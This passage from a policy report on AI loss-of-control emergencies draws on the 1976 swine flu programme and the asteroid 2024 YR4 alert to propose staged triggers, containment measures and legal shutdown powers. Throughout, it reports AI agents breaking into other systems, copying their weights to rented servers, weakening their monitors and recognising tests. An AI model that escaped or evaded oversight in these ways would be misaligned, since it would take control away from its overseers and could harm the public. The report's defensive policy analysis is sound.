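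That January, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. The virus seemed to have passed from person to person, which nobody had reported on such a scale since the 1920s. People under 50 probably had no immunity to it. Scientists also linked this kind of virus to the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans.

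Over the next four weeks, army doctors, state officials and university researchers looked for more cases. They found 13 sick men in all, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits, though the CDC's later account puts the number at more than 200. They found no spread outside the camp, and the World Health Organization knew of none abroad. The virus might have died out, or it might have been spreading unnoticed and could return in the autumn.

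On 10 March the government's advisory committee on immunisation met to consider the evidence. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, while the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. Nobody shared a number at the meeting, because the members regarded such figures as personal judgements rather than science.

A rough calculation suggests that the silence mattered. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) later estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it, and assumed that vaccine would cost $1 per person to buy and deliver. For 213 million people, C is then $0.213 billion. If half of them accepted a vaccine that protected 70% of those who took it, e would be 0.35 and the threshold would be about 10%, in the middle of the committee's private range. On these figures, a member who put the probability at 2% should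 have given the opposite advice to one who put it at 20%, but both gave the same advice.

### Two decisions with one deadline

David Sencer, the CDC's director, sent a memorandum through his department to President Gerald Ford with four options. The government could do nothing. It could have manufacturers make enough vaccine for everyone, buy some of it for groups such as soldiers and Medicare patients, and leave the rest to the market. It could run a vaccination programme entirely through federal and state agencies. Or it could buy vaccine for the whole population and use both public clinics and private doctors. Sencer recommended the last option, which would cost $134 million.

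He called the choice "go or no go" and gave the government two weeks. The government did have to decide quickly whether to have the vaccine made. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished making the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. But the government did not have to decide in March whether to inject anyone in October.

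A short delay would have greatly reduced the benefit of manufacturing the vaccine but done much less harm to the vaccination campaign. Officials could have ordered the vaccine at once and waited for more evidence before using it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

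CDC staff had a case against stockpiling the vaccine. It took two weeks to produce immunity, infected people fell ill within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Sencer's colleagues also imagined officials being accused of letting people die while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

Officials expressed less uncertainty as the warning moved up through the government. Sencer's memorandum described odds of 2% to 20% as a "strong possibility". David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability and was told it was unknown. He reasoned that it had to be more than zero, and that no politician could later defend having ignored the risk. On 15 March, five days after the committee met, he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976".

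Ford's aides warned him that he would look like an alarmist if no pandemic came and be blamed for doing too little if one did. One aide thought that the memorandum would leak if Ford rejected it. On 24 March Ford brought scientists to the White House, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. Alexander was not invited. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He asked for objections and heard none. He then offered to speak privately to anyone with doubts and waited in the Oval Office, but nobody raised any. One of the experts later regretted keeping quiet.

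Ford announced the programme that afternoon. He asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### Forty million injections

Vaccinations began on 1 October, after disputes over children's doses and over who would pay if the vaccine injured someone. The day before, Schoenbaum and his colleagues had published their analysis. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic, they found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not produce the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over could justify its cost if more than 59% of them accepted. In an August poll, only 53% of Americans had said they intended to get the shot.

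On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. The county and nine states suspended vaccinations. The CDC then explained that, of every 100,000 people in their early seventies, about 10 to 12 would die on any given day with or without a vaccine. The agency had expected such coincidences but had not warned the public. Similar coincidences will follow any emergency measure that affects millions of people, so officials should publish the expected number beforehand.

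In late November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among people who had been vaccinated. Federal officials stopped the programme on 16 December. By then it had immunised more than 40 million people, twice as many as any previous influenza campaign had in a season. Only one new case of swine flu that autumn lacked a direct link to pigs. In January the advisory committee estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 to 200,000 injections, which implies 200 to 400 cases among 40 million people. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a more recent review, gives the higher rate for 1976 but notes that later studies of the link have produced inconsistent results.

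Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme, defended the decision to vaccinate. They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also point out that in 1918 influenza appeared at an army camp in April but did not break out widely until late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 proved little. They add that if the virus had returned, the vaccine's protection would have easily outweighed the small risk of paralysis.

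That is a good reason to make the vaccine, which was cheap compared with the disaster it might prevent, but a weaker reason to give it to 40 million people after seven months in which the virus had not spread. A pandemic was less likely in October than it had been in March, and the plan did not allow for that change.

### The question nobody answered

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend making Alexander's question routine. Before officials commit, their advisers should write down what evidence, about what and by when, would make the officials change course, and what they would do instead. Neustadt and Fineberg do not conclude that Ford should have ignored the warning.

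Setting a condition for vaccination in advance would have helped Ford in the summer. His advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, which had been just as true in March, so he had no reason to reconsider. If the plan had specified that vaccination would begin only after a second outbreak of a certain size, everyone could have seen by October that the condition had not been met.

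Such a trigger would also have been a gamble. Leading sceptics in the states claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but that is easy to claim afterwards. The actual campaign had six months of preparation and still took 11 weeks to vaccinate about a fifth of the population. A fast-moving virus would have infected many people before they could be vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg nonetheless think waiting would have served the country well, partly because a visible outbreak would have made doctors, politicians and the public cooperate. Alexander had expected the same, and thought that if the flu hit Denver, Seattle would move fast.

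They also advise officials to ask for probabilities, even from experts who dislike giving them. When two people give different numbers, they have to explain their reasoning to each other. The government should have scientists from outside the field check that reasoning, since specialists who work closely together can persuade one another to be overconfident.

### How often alarms are false

One memorable false alarm does not show that false alarms are common. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a large two-volume study of how governments respond to early evidence of harm. The first volume, from 2001, examined whether governments could have acted sooner on a selection of health and environmental hazards. According to Cambridge Network, it covered concerns that people did not take seriously enough at first but that later proved justified. Like Clarke and Eddy's book on Cassandras,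 it could not measure how often alarms are false.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner on false alarms. According to BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'*, the overall message was that scientists' early alarms over new technologies are rarely false. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may restrict something before they have proof that it is harmful.

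A review of alleged false alarms can show that people use the label too freely, but not what share of all alarms are false, because most alarms never get enough attention for anyone to label them. Suppose scientists raise 1,000 alarms and 900 are wrong. Critics label 50 of the 1,000 as false alarms, and reviewers find that only five of those 50 were clearly false. A reader might conclude that false alarms are rare, even though nine in ten alarms were wrong.

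The study has critics on both sides. Cambridge Network reports the complaint that the precautionary principle is a blunt instrument for beating new technologies to death. From the environmental side, Meynen (2013), in a review also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, called the second volume a must-read but objected that it treats each hazard in a separate chapter, and found its conclusions soft. Neither criticism helps a minister choose a reliable starting figure for p. Hazards like lead in petrol, which did their damage over decades, would also be a poor guide to an agent that spreads overnight.

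### An asteroid that set off the alarm

Officials responded to asteroid 2024 YR4 with much less fuss, although the probability that it would cause a disaster was once as high as the lower estimates for swine flu. A telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024, and NASA later estimated that it was more than 50 metres across. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was about 20 metres across, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

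Astronomers had agreed in advance that a 1% chance of impact would require a formal warning, so nobody had to argue about whether the evidence was good enough when the estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 was 1.3% on 29 January 2025. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) went to the UN's space office and to the group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids. NASA (2025) also sent the required notices to other parts of the US government.

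The probability then rose before it fell. Early observations left a wide range of possible orbits, only a few of which hit the Earth. As new observations ruled out some of the orbits that missed, those that hit made up a larger share of the rest. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that the agency's estimate peaked at 2.8% on 18 February. The next day, observations from a large telescope in Chile halved that estimate. By 24 February the probability was 0.004%, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025).

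Richard Binzel devised the scale astronomers use to rank impact risks. He explained in Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* that an asteroid will either hit or miss, and that any probability in between reflects only what observers do not yet know. Under his scale's rule for standing down, an asteroid of this kind returns to level zero when its chance of impact falls below one in 1,000.

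The alarm was false in the sense that no impact was coming, but it did little harm. The trigger started notifications and further observations, which cost little compared with evacuating a city or launching a spacecraft. With nearly eight years left, waiting a month hardly limited any later action. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls the episode an invaluable test of its notification process.

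### Why AI has no equivalent of an orbit

A 1% trigger works for asteroids because different teams can apply the same laws of motion to the same observations. Three centres calculated the final figure for 2024 YR4. Each new observation narrows the range of possible orbits, and observing the asteroid does not change its course.

None of this holds for a suspected loss of control. No accepted theory converts test results into a probability that an agent will escape or do serious damage. Outsiders often lack the evidence to repeat a developer's calculation, and more testing may not reduce the uncertainty if the model recognises the tests. If a government adopted "1% chance of loss of control" as its trigger, officials would argue during the emergency about whether they had reached it.

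Governments can base decisions on facts that people with opposite views about AI would accept. They may be unable to agree on how dangerous an AI agent is, but engineers can usually establish whether it entered someone else's system. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested a trigger of this kind, a second outbreak of a given size, which did not require anyone to estimate the chance of a pandemic.

### Triggers in stages

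The following scheme is an illustration and would need testing. It separates preparing a response from using it, as Ford's advisers failed to do.

| Stage | Trigger | What officials must do | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | A developer cannot explain within a day why an agent broke its limits | Have someone outside the company examine the evidence | The records account for what the agent did |
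| 2. Prepare | The agent has entered someone else's system, or a second source confirms that it may have left the developer's | Convene the lead agency and get emergency measures ready | The developer and the system's owner agree that the access has ended |
| 3. Decide | The agent is still running outside, and the developer cannot stop it | Ask a minister or the president whether to use the measures | Searches find no running copy for an agreed period |

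Under this scheme, the unexplained takeover of an OpenAI service on 5 July 2026 would probably have reached stage 1, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The Medicare breach would have reached stage 2 by 12 August but never stage 3. But a company applying the first trigger to itself might have carried on after the alert of 27 June, because on-call staff thought they had explained it. That is a reason to let an outsider ask to see the explanation.

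Staging also fits the decision rule, because it takes much less evidence to justify a cheap step than an expensive one. The figures below are again made up, with L at $100 billion.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Better than doing nothing if p exceeds | Better than the previous response if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $5 million | 10% | 0.05% | |
| Medium | $0.5 billion | 50% | 1% | 1.2% |
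| Drastic | $10 billion | 80% | 12.5% | 32% |

The last column matters most in a real decision. A drastic response beats doing nothing once the threat has a 12.5% chance of being real, and its supporters will naturally make that comparison. But it costs $9.5 billion more than the medium response and prevents only another 30% of the loss, so it is worth choosing only when the threat has at least about a one-in-three chance of being real. Sencer's memorandum obscured a similar comparison because its four options did not include making the vaccine and stockpiling it, which was the serious alternative to vaccinating everyone.

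Staged triggers also have weaknesses. A company may avoid looking for facts it would have to report to the government, or word its description of a breach to fall just short of the definition. An agent may also do something that no trigger covers. A senior duty officer should therefore be able to raise the stage without a trigger, if the officer records the reason and a second official reviews it within hours. A trigger can also be so sensitive that every odd log entry starts a meeting, but this is easier to correct because officials can count the meetings and adjust the trigger.

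An agent can also jump from stage 1 to stage 3 faster than officials can meet, and waiting for each fact in turn would then waste the time the scheme is meant to save. Stage 2 should therefore begin whenever engineers think the next stage could arrive before the lead agency could prepare for it. As with the roosters, preparation has to start early if it would soon be impossible, even when the decision to use what was prepared can wait.

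## Emergency measures and the power to order them

Officials who decide to act on a suspected loss of control usually need a company to carry out the decision. A developer can stop its own agent, a cloud provider can suspend an account, and a telecoms operator can close a link, but ministers can't do any of these things directly. Governments therefore need to know what each measure can achieve and whether they can force a company to take it.

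### The American guide for developers

The most detailed official procedure is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary guide of 16 October. It contains ten practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** watch agents for unexpected activity, and protect the monitors from them.
- **Respond:** keep the evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
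- **Recover:** check that containment works before restarting.
- **Report:** tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Much of this is ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies built it on NIST's general guidance, which *Incident Response Recommendations* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) had recently revised. The main difference is that the developer's own system is the source of a control incident, whereas defenders against a hacker protect the system under attack. The quickest remedy is therefore often to switch something off at the developer's end. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves money or operates machinery without permission.

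The guide calls on developers to decide in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios and to automate the response where they can. According to The Vanguard USA, developers' shutdown policies should cover failed controls and broken monitors as well as unintended activity. The rule about monitors is especially useful because staff stop an agent when they can no longer see what it is doing, without having to prove that it did anything wrong.

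The agencies left severity scoring to future work and wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so they have to work out their side of the response themselves.

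### Five measures, from mildest to most drastic

The times below are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared.

| Measure | Who can do it | Time needed | What it breaks | Reversible? | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence and monitor | Developer, cloud company, owner of any system the agent reached | Minutes | Very little | Yes | The agent acts faster than people can watch, or can alter the logs |
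| Revoke credentials and isolate systems | The same organisations | Seconds to hours | Other software that relies on the same credentials or machines | Yes | The agent has other credentials or another way in |
| Pause training or use | Developer | Minutes | Research schedules and customers' services | Yes, but customers keep their losses | A copy of the model's weights is outside the developer's control |
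| Restrict a cloud service or data centre | The company that runs it | Minutes for an account, hours for a building | Other customers' services | Mostly | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Restrict networks | Network operators | Hours or longer | Payments, hospitals, telephones and the response itself | Partly | Copies can run offline or in other countries |

### Keeping the evidence

A developer's first job is to stop its systems from deleting anything. The National Law Review guide lists what to preserve: the model's weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), network logs, and the actions that the developer's controls rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they had no effect, but they may be the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do. The guide also recommends that people verify the key facts, and that any AI model helping them come from a different model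 family than the suspect model.

None of this costs much, though it can conflict with privacy rules that require companies to delete data. A more common problem is deleting logs too soon. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the evidence. The Mitiga executive adds that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent cannot reach.

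An AI agent may keep acting while investigators watch it. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system during those weeks.

### Revoking credentials and isolating systems

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software log in to other systems. If an agent has stolen a cloud company's key, revoking it should lock the agent out within seconds. The owner of the key can do this without knowing why the agent took it.

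Companies are often slow to revoke an exposed key because they don't know what else depends on it. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports a finding by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials. Of the valid credentials it discovered in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, suggests that companies draw up a decision tree beforehand, showing what they can isolate without breaking anything important and the consequences of doing nothing.

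Participants at NIST's workshop favoured containing an agent according to its permissions, ExecutiveGov reports. If an agent can use an email system, a code library and two cloud accounts, responders would cut it off from all of them rather than just unplug one machine. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and other traditional safeguards essential but possibly insufficient.

Slow decisions can cancel the benefit of fast tools. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline "can still take an hour". An agent that rents a new server every five minutes would add 12 in that time. Roth was discussing criminals and spies who use AI tools, who are also the main concern of the guidance covered in Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic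 AI intrusions* (2026), but the delay would be just as harmful if no criminal were involved.

Locking an agent out also fails if it has left itself another way in. OpenAI had revoked its agents' credentials less than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under the October guide, developers should now rebuild compromised environments, look for hidden communication channels and check whether similar agents were involved.

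### Pausing a model

A developer can pause a training run and later resume it from the last checkpoint. If the run uses 100,000 chips that would each cost $2 an hour to rent, a week's pause would waste about $34 million of computing. That is much less than the losses that would justify an emergency response.

Pausing a model that people already use can do more harm. A company might lose customer service for a day, or a hospital might lose the system that sorts its scans. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they cannot tell how far an incident has spread. The October guide limits this problem by calling for an automatic shutdown of the affected agents and a pause for similar ones, without requiring a developer to turn off everything it runs.

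A pause works only on the copies that the developer controls. Anyone who has the model's weights and enough computing power can run it. If an agent has copied its weights to a rented server, pausing the original stops it from making more copies but does not affect the one already on the server. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer pause the copies that other people run.

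Restarting needs as much care as stopping. The guide recommends rebuilding from versions that the developer has verified, testing the monitors and shutdown controls, and replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Senior leaders should then record the risk they are accepting. If the incident happened during training, the developer also has to avoid teaching the model to hide the behaviour better, which could happen if training simply penalised whatever the monitors detected.

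### Data centres and networks

A cloud company can suspend a suspicious customer's account without disrupting other customers. Closing the whole data centre may cut off thousands of unrelated customers, and closing just two or three data centres may achieve little. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that an incident that has spread beyond one data centre probably involves many copies or many agents, so the necessary response may go straight from one data centre to much of the industry.

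Restricting networks can slow an agent even when nobody knows where all its copies are. Operators might block traffic to one cloud region, separate parts of the national network, or cut links to other countries. Broader cuts interfere more with banks, hospitals and the engineers trying to fix the problem. A copy that already has computing power may keep running and reconnect later.

A 2025 RAND analysis by Vermeer considered last resorts for stopping an AI system that had spread around the world. In Gruetzemacher's summary, the options were using specialised AI tools to hunt or hinder the system, shutting down the global internet, and disabling electronics over very large areas. Vermeer judged a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult and was unsure that the AI tools could compete with the system. Disabling electronics on that scale would itself be a catastrophe. Governments should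 not leave an agent running in the belief that one of these options will work later.

### Automatic brakes and deliberate escalation

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when instruments detect unsafe conditions. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, such as when AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow. Circuit-breakers should act immediately and be easy to reset.

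If an AI system is working against the people trying to control it, he recommends instead that officials escalate in steps, seek approval at a higher level for each one, and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| Class | Scale of the response | If the cause is accidental | If the system is resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than one data centre | Automatic shutdown and human checks | Closer monitoring and isolation |
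| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; dividing national networks | Cutting networks and computing power, with help from other countries |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Responders have to know the cause to choose a column, but finding it may take weeks. It would be more practical to make measures that cause little disruption automatic whatever the cause, and to require a decision for anything that would hurt the public. Gruetzemacher comes close to this approach at the top of the scale, where he says circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable because a false alarm would do so much damage.

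He also wants a broken circuit-breaker to leave the AI system disconnected. That is the right default for an agent in a developer's test, but a hospital would need a way to work without its AI software whenever the breaker failed.

The framework is most useful for deciding when to end a shutdown. He argues that if officials reconnect networks before dealing with every copy, the original danger may return. He suggests first bringing systems back in a limited "safe mode". He also points out that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would reduce the damage from a shutdown, which would make leaders more willing to order one if necessary.

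These proposals come from one researcher, who has not tested them in an incident or an exercise. Gruetzemacher defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but his mildest category includes events that a developer can easily stop.

### When the developer refuses

So far every company has cooperated. But suppose an evaluator finds signs that an agent in a company's training run has tried to copy the model to a rented server. The company thinks the evaluator has misread a routine backup and refuses to pause the run. Nobody has found a copy or come to any harm.

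Legislators wrote the main emergency laws for wars, sanctions, floods and unsafe products. No court appears to have ruled on using them to stop a suspect AI model, so the interpretations below are untested.

### What the president could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and require companies to put government orders first. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The act also lets the government demand information and require companies to keep records. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

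In the example, the act would therefore be a reasonable basis for demanding the company's logs, but a weak one for ordering a pause. A government lawyer could argue that chips are facilities and that the president may allocate them away from the training run. The company would answer that Congress passed the act to get things produced, and that nothing in it mentions stopping research. Even if the government won, the maximum fine for wilfully disobeying the order would be $10,000. A responsible person could also go to prison for up to a year, and the government could seek an injunction. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, so officials need to check that it is still in force before including it in a plan.

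The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broader power to block transactions and freeze property. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The act even allows the president to block property during an investigation, which would help when the government only suspects a threat. But the property must involve a foreign interest, and here an American company is training its own model in the United States. The argument for using the act would be stronger if the rented server were abroad. Relying on the company's foreign shareholders would be a weak argument.

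The act also does not let the president restrict the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. A developer would probably argue that a model's outputs, and perhaps its weights, have the same protection.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency or a state of public peril. To close facilities for communication by wire, the president has to proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. Most data travels by cable, so the stricter test would apply to cutting off a data centre. It is uncertain whether a data centre itself counts as a wire facility. In any case, a company can keep training a model after its link to the outside world is cut, so section 706 might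 contain the model but would not pause its training.

Criminal law may help more with copies of an agent that have already escaped. In 2021 a court let the FBI delete hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States without asking the owners first. A judge might allow the same for an agent's copies, but the FBI would need evidence of a crime, and a suspicious log at a company that denies everything may not be enough.

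The president cannot simply assume the missing authority himself. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. Congress could grant that authority. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that American legislators were considering an AI Kill Switch Act, though it was at a very early stage.

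### What Britain, the EU and China could order

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities, confiscate property or create new offences. If a British company refused to pause, regulations could in principle prohibit it from running the model.

The government can make emergency regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The regulations must be necessary, urgent and proportionate, and ministers must have reason to think that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. Ministers could argue that a model's possible escape already "threatens serious damage". The company would reply that one disputed log does not show that anything is about to happen. The courts have never had to decide, since no government used these powers in the act's first 20 years,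 even during the Covid pandemic.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and can evaluate it for systemic risks. It can then request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only Western law discussed here that legislators wrote with such models in mind. But it generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. If the European company in the example were still training an unreleased model, the Commission might have no power to make it stop, and national governments would then have to use their own laws. The process also looks too slow for an emergency, because the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the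 developer first.

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, applies to sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society. Local and national governments can close premises, restrict the use of equipment, and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. On its face, this would cover a training run. Officials would have to classify the event as a natural disaster, an accident, a public health event or a public security event. An escaped AI agent could be an accident or a public security event. The law requires officials to act proportionately and prefer the less harmful option, but a company would have little chance of getting a court to overrule the government during an emergency.

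The answer for each measure, on these untested readings, looks like this:

| Measure | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Probably, through the Defense Production Act or a criminal investigation | Yes, with emergency regulations | Yes, for models that the AI Act covers | Yes |
| Revoke credentials and isolate | Doubtful without a court order | Yes, with emergency regulations | The Commission can request it after an evaluation | Yes |
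| Pause training or use | No clear power | Yes, if an emergency is about to occur | Use, yes; training before release, doubtful | Probably |
| Restrict a data centre | Doubtful | Yes, with emergency regulations | Left to national governments | Yes |
| Restrict networks | Cables only in war or under threat of war | Yes; ministers also have powers over telecoms operators | Left to national governments | Yes, in particular regions with the central government's approval |

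The US government's power to order a pause is surprisingly weak, given that most of the leading developers are American. The White House would probably get a pause by persuading the company or threatening it, for example with the loss of government contracts. That may work, but a court would have no order to review.

### Britain's argument over a shutdown power

In May 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding an emergency shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the plan, including some Conservatives. The proposal would have let the secretary of state turn off AI systems or data centres that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, hold regular exercises, and improve their monitoring before reopening after an incident.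 The government did not endorse the proposal.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords in early September. He said that the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", and that ministers would use the new power only as a last resort.

The Cabinet Office rejected the call for a "kill switch" on Friday 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that the bill would already strengthen the security of essential services and data centres. Officials were still considering whether the most significant risks required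 further targeted measures.

The amendment did not depend on turning off AI everywhere, though the government was right that Britain cannot turn off a model that runs in Texas. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and supported Sobel's version, had argued in May that ministers should be able to intervene when someone uses British data centres for an attack or develops a dangerous system on British soil. The government's September reply addressed neither case. Shutting down servers that an escaped agent had rented in Slough would be useful even if other copies were running abroad.

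The usefulness of a British shutdown order depends on where the computing is. If nine-tenths of an AI agent's servers are in other countries, the order would leave most of them running. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported a related complaint that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. That remedy would take years, and British suppliers would profit from it. Until then, Britain would depend on foreign governments and companies to shut down the servers abroad.

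The better objection to the amendment is that ministers may have enough power without it. They have powers under the Civil Contingencies Act, and the bill as introduced would also let them direct regulated organisations, including data centres, to deal with a threat to national security, for example by isolating high-risk systems. But a direction to a data centre would go to the company that runs the building, and it is unclear whether ministers could use it against a customer's model that posed no threat to the building's own systems. Clement-Jones therefore had good reason to complain that the power was unclear. Ministers could have answered much of his complaint by explaining how they would use existing laws.

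The government returned to the subject on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consultation with industry, later regulations would set out the details. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed putting the AI Security Institute's powers into law, Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports. That would be useful alongside a shutdown power, because ministers need a reliable way to find out what a model has done before they order it shut down.

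Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill that would in effect halt the development of superintelligent AI. A permanent ban on a kind of research needs a much stronger justification than the power in the amendments to shut down one system for a few days.

### How a government could abuse the power

If ministers can use a power on suspicion, they could also use it on a pretext to punish a developer that criticised them, help a competitor they preferred, or turn off a service that their opponents used to organise. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the Chinese authorities cut off most internet access in the region for about ten months, citing public order.

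Even emergency powers granted for good reasons tend to outlast their purpose. A national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but failed to override his veto.

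Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has raised a similar concern about the British bill. He noted that the government's 64 amendments would give ministers new powers over technology suppliers and contracts. In Mondaq's view, the bill was giving more to the executive than to those who scrutinise it.

Experts on AI policy have also been doubtful about compulsion. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists rated government restrictions, mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards as the least promising, and voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks as the most promising. But they answered before the incidents of 2026, and were judging how to make developers more careful over the long term.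 Incentives to disclose do not help when a company has disclosed a suspicious agent but refuses to stop it.

### Limits on an emergency order

The Civil Contingencies Act has the best safeguards of the laws described here. Ministers must state what the emergency is and declare that the legal conditions are met. Their regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or seven days after being laid before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them. Parliament can also amend or cancel the regulations, and courts can strike them down. The longest prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, which protects citizens but may not deter a company worth a trillion dollars.

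Sobel's amendment also had safeguards, under which the government would have given data-centre operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. This is fair for a planned closure, but in an emergency an operator could use the notice period to keep a dangerous system running while the lawyers argued. An emergency order should therefore take effect immediately, with a hearing within days. The steel companies waited eight weeks for the Supreme Court's ruling, although a lower court had ruled in their favour after three. A wrongly paused developer could lose its lead over a competitor in that time.

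In a workable system, one minister might sign an order lasting 72 hours after receiving written advice from the AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. The order would name one model, the machines covered and the evidence for acting. A judge with access to secret evidence and an independent technical adviser would then decide whether the order could continue for up to 30 days, and anything longer would need a vote in the legislature. If the alarm turned out to be false, the government would compensate a company that had cooperated. Section 706 already provides for compensation when the president takes over or closes wire facilities. Paying for mistakes would make ministers more careful and give developers less financial reason to hide a problem.

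A 30-day limit may be too short for investigators to find every copy of an agent, and lifting the order before they finish could let the agent spread again. Ministers should be able to ask for more time, but they should have to bring new evidence, such as the results of the search so far, because the legislature would learn nothing from hearing every month that an agent might still be out there.

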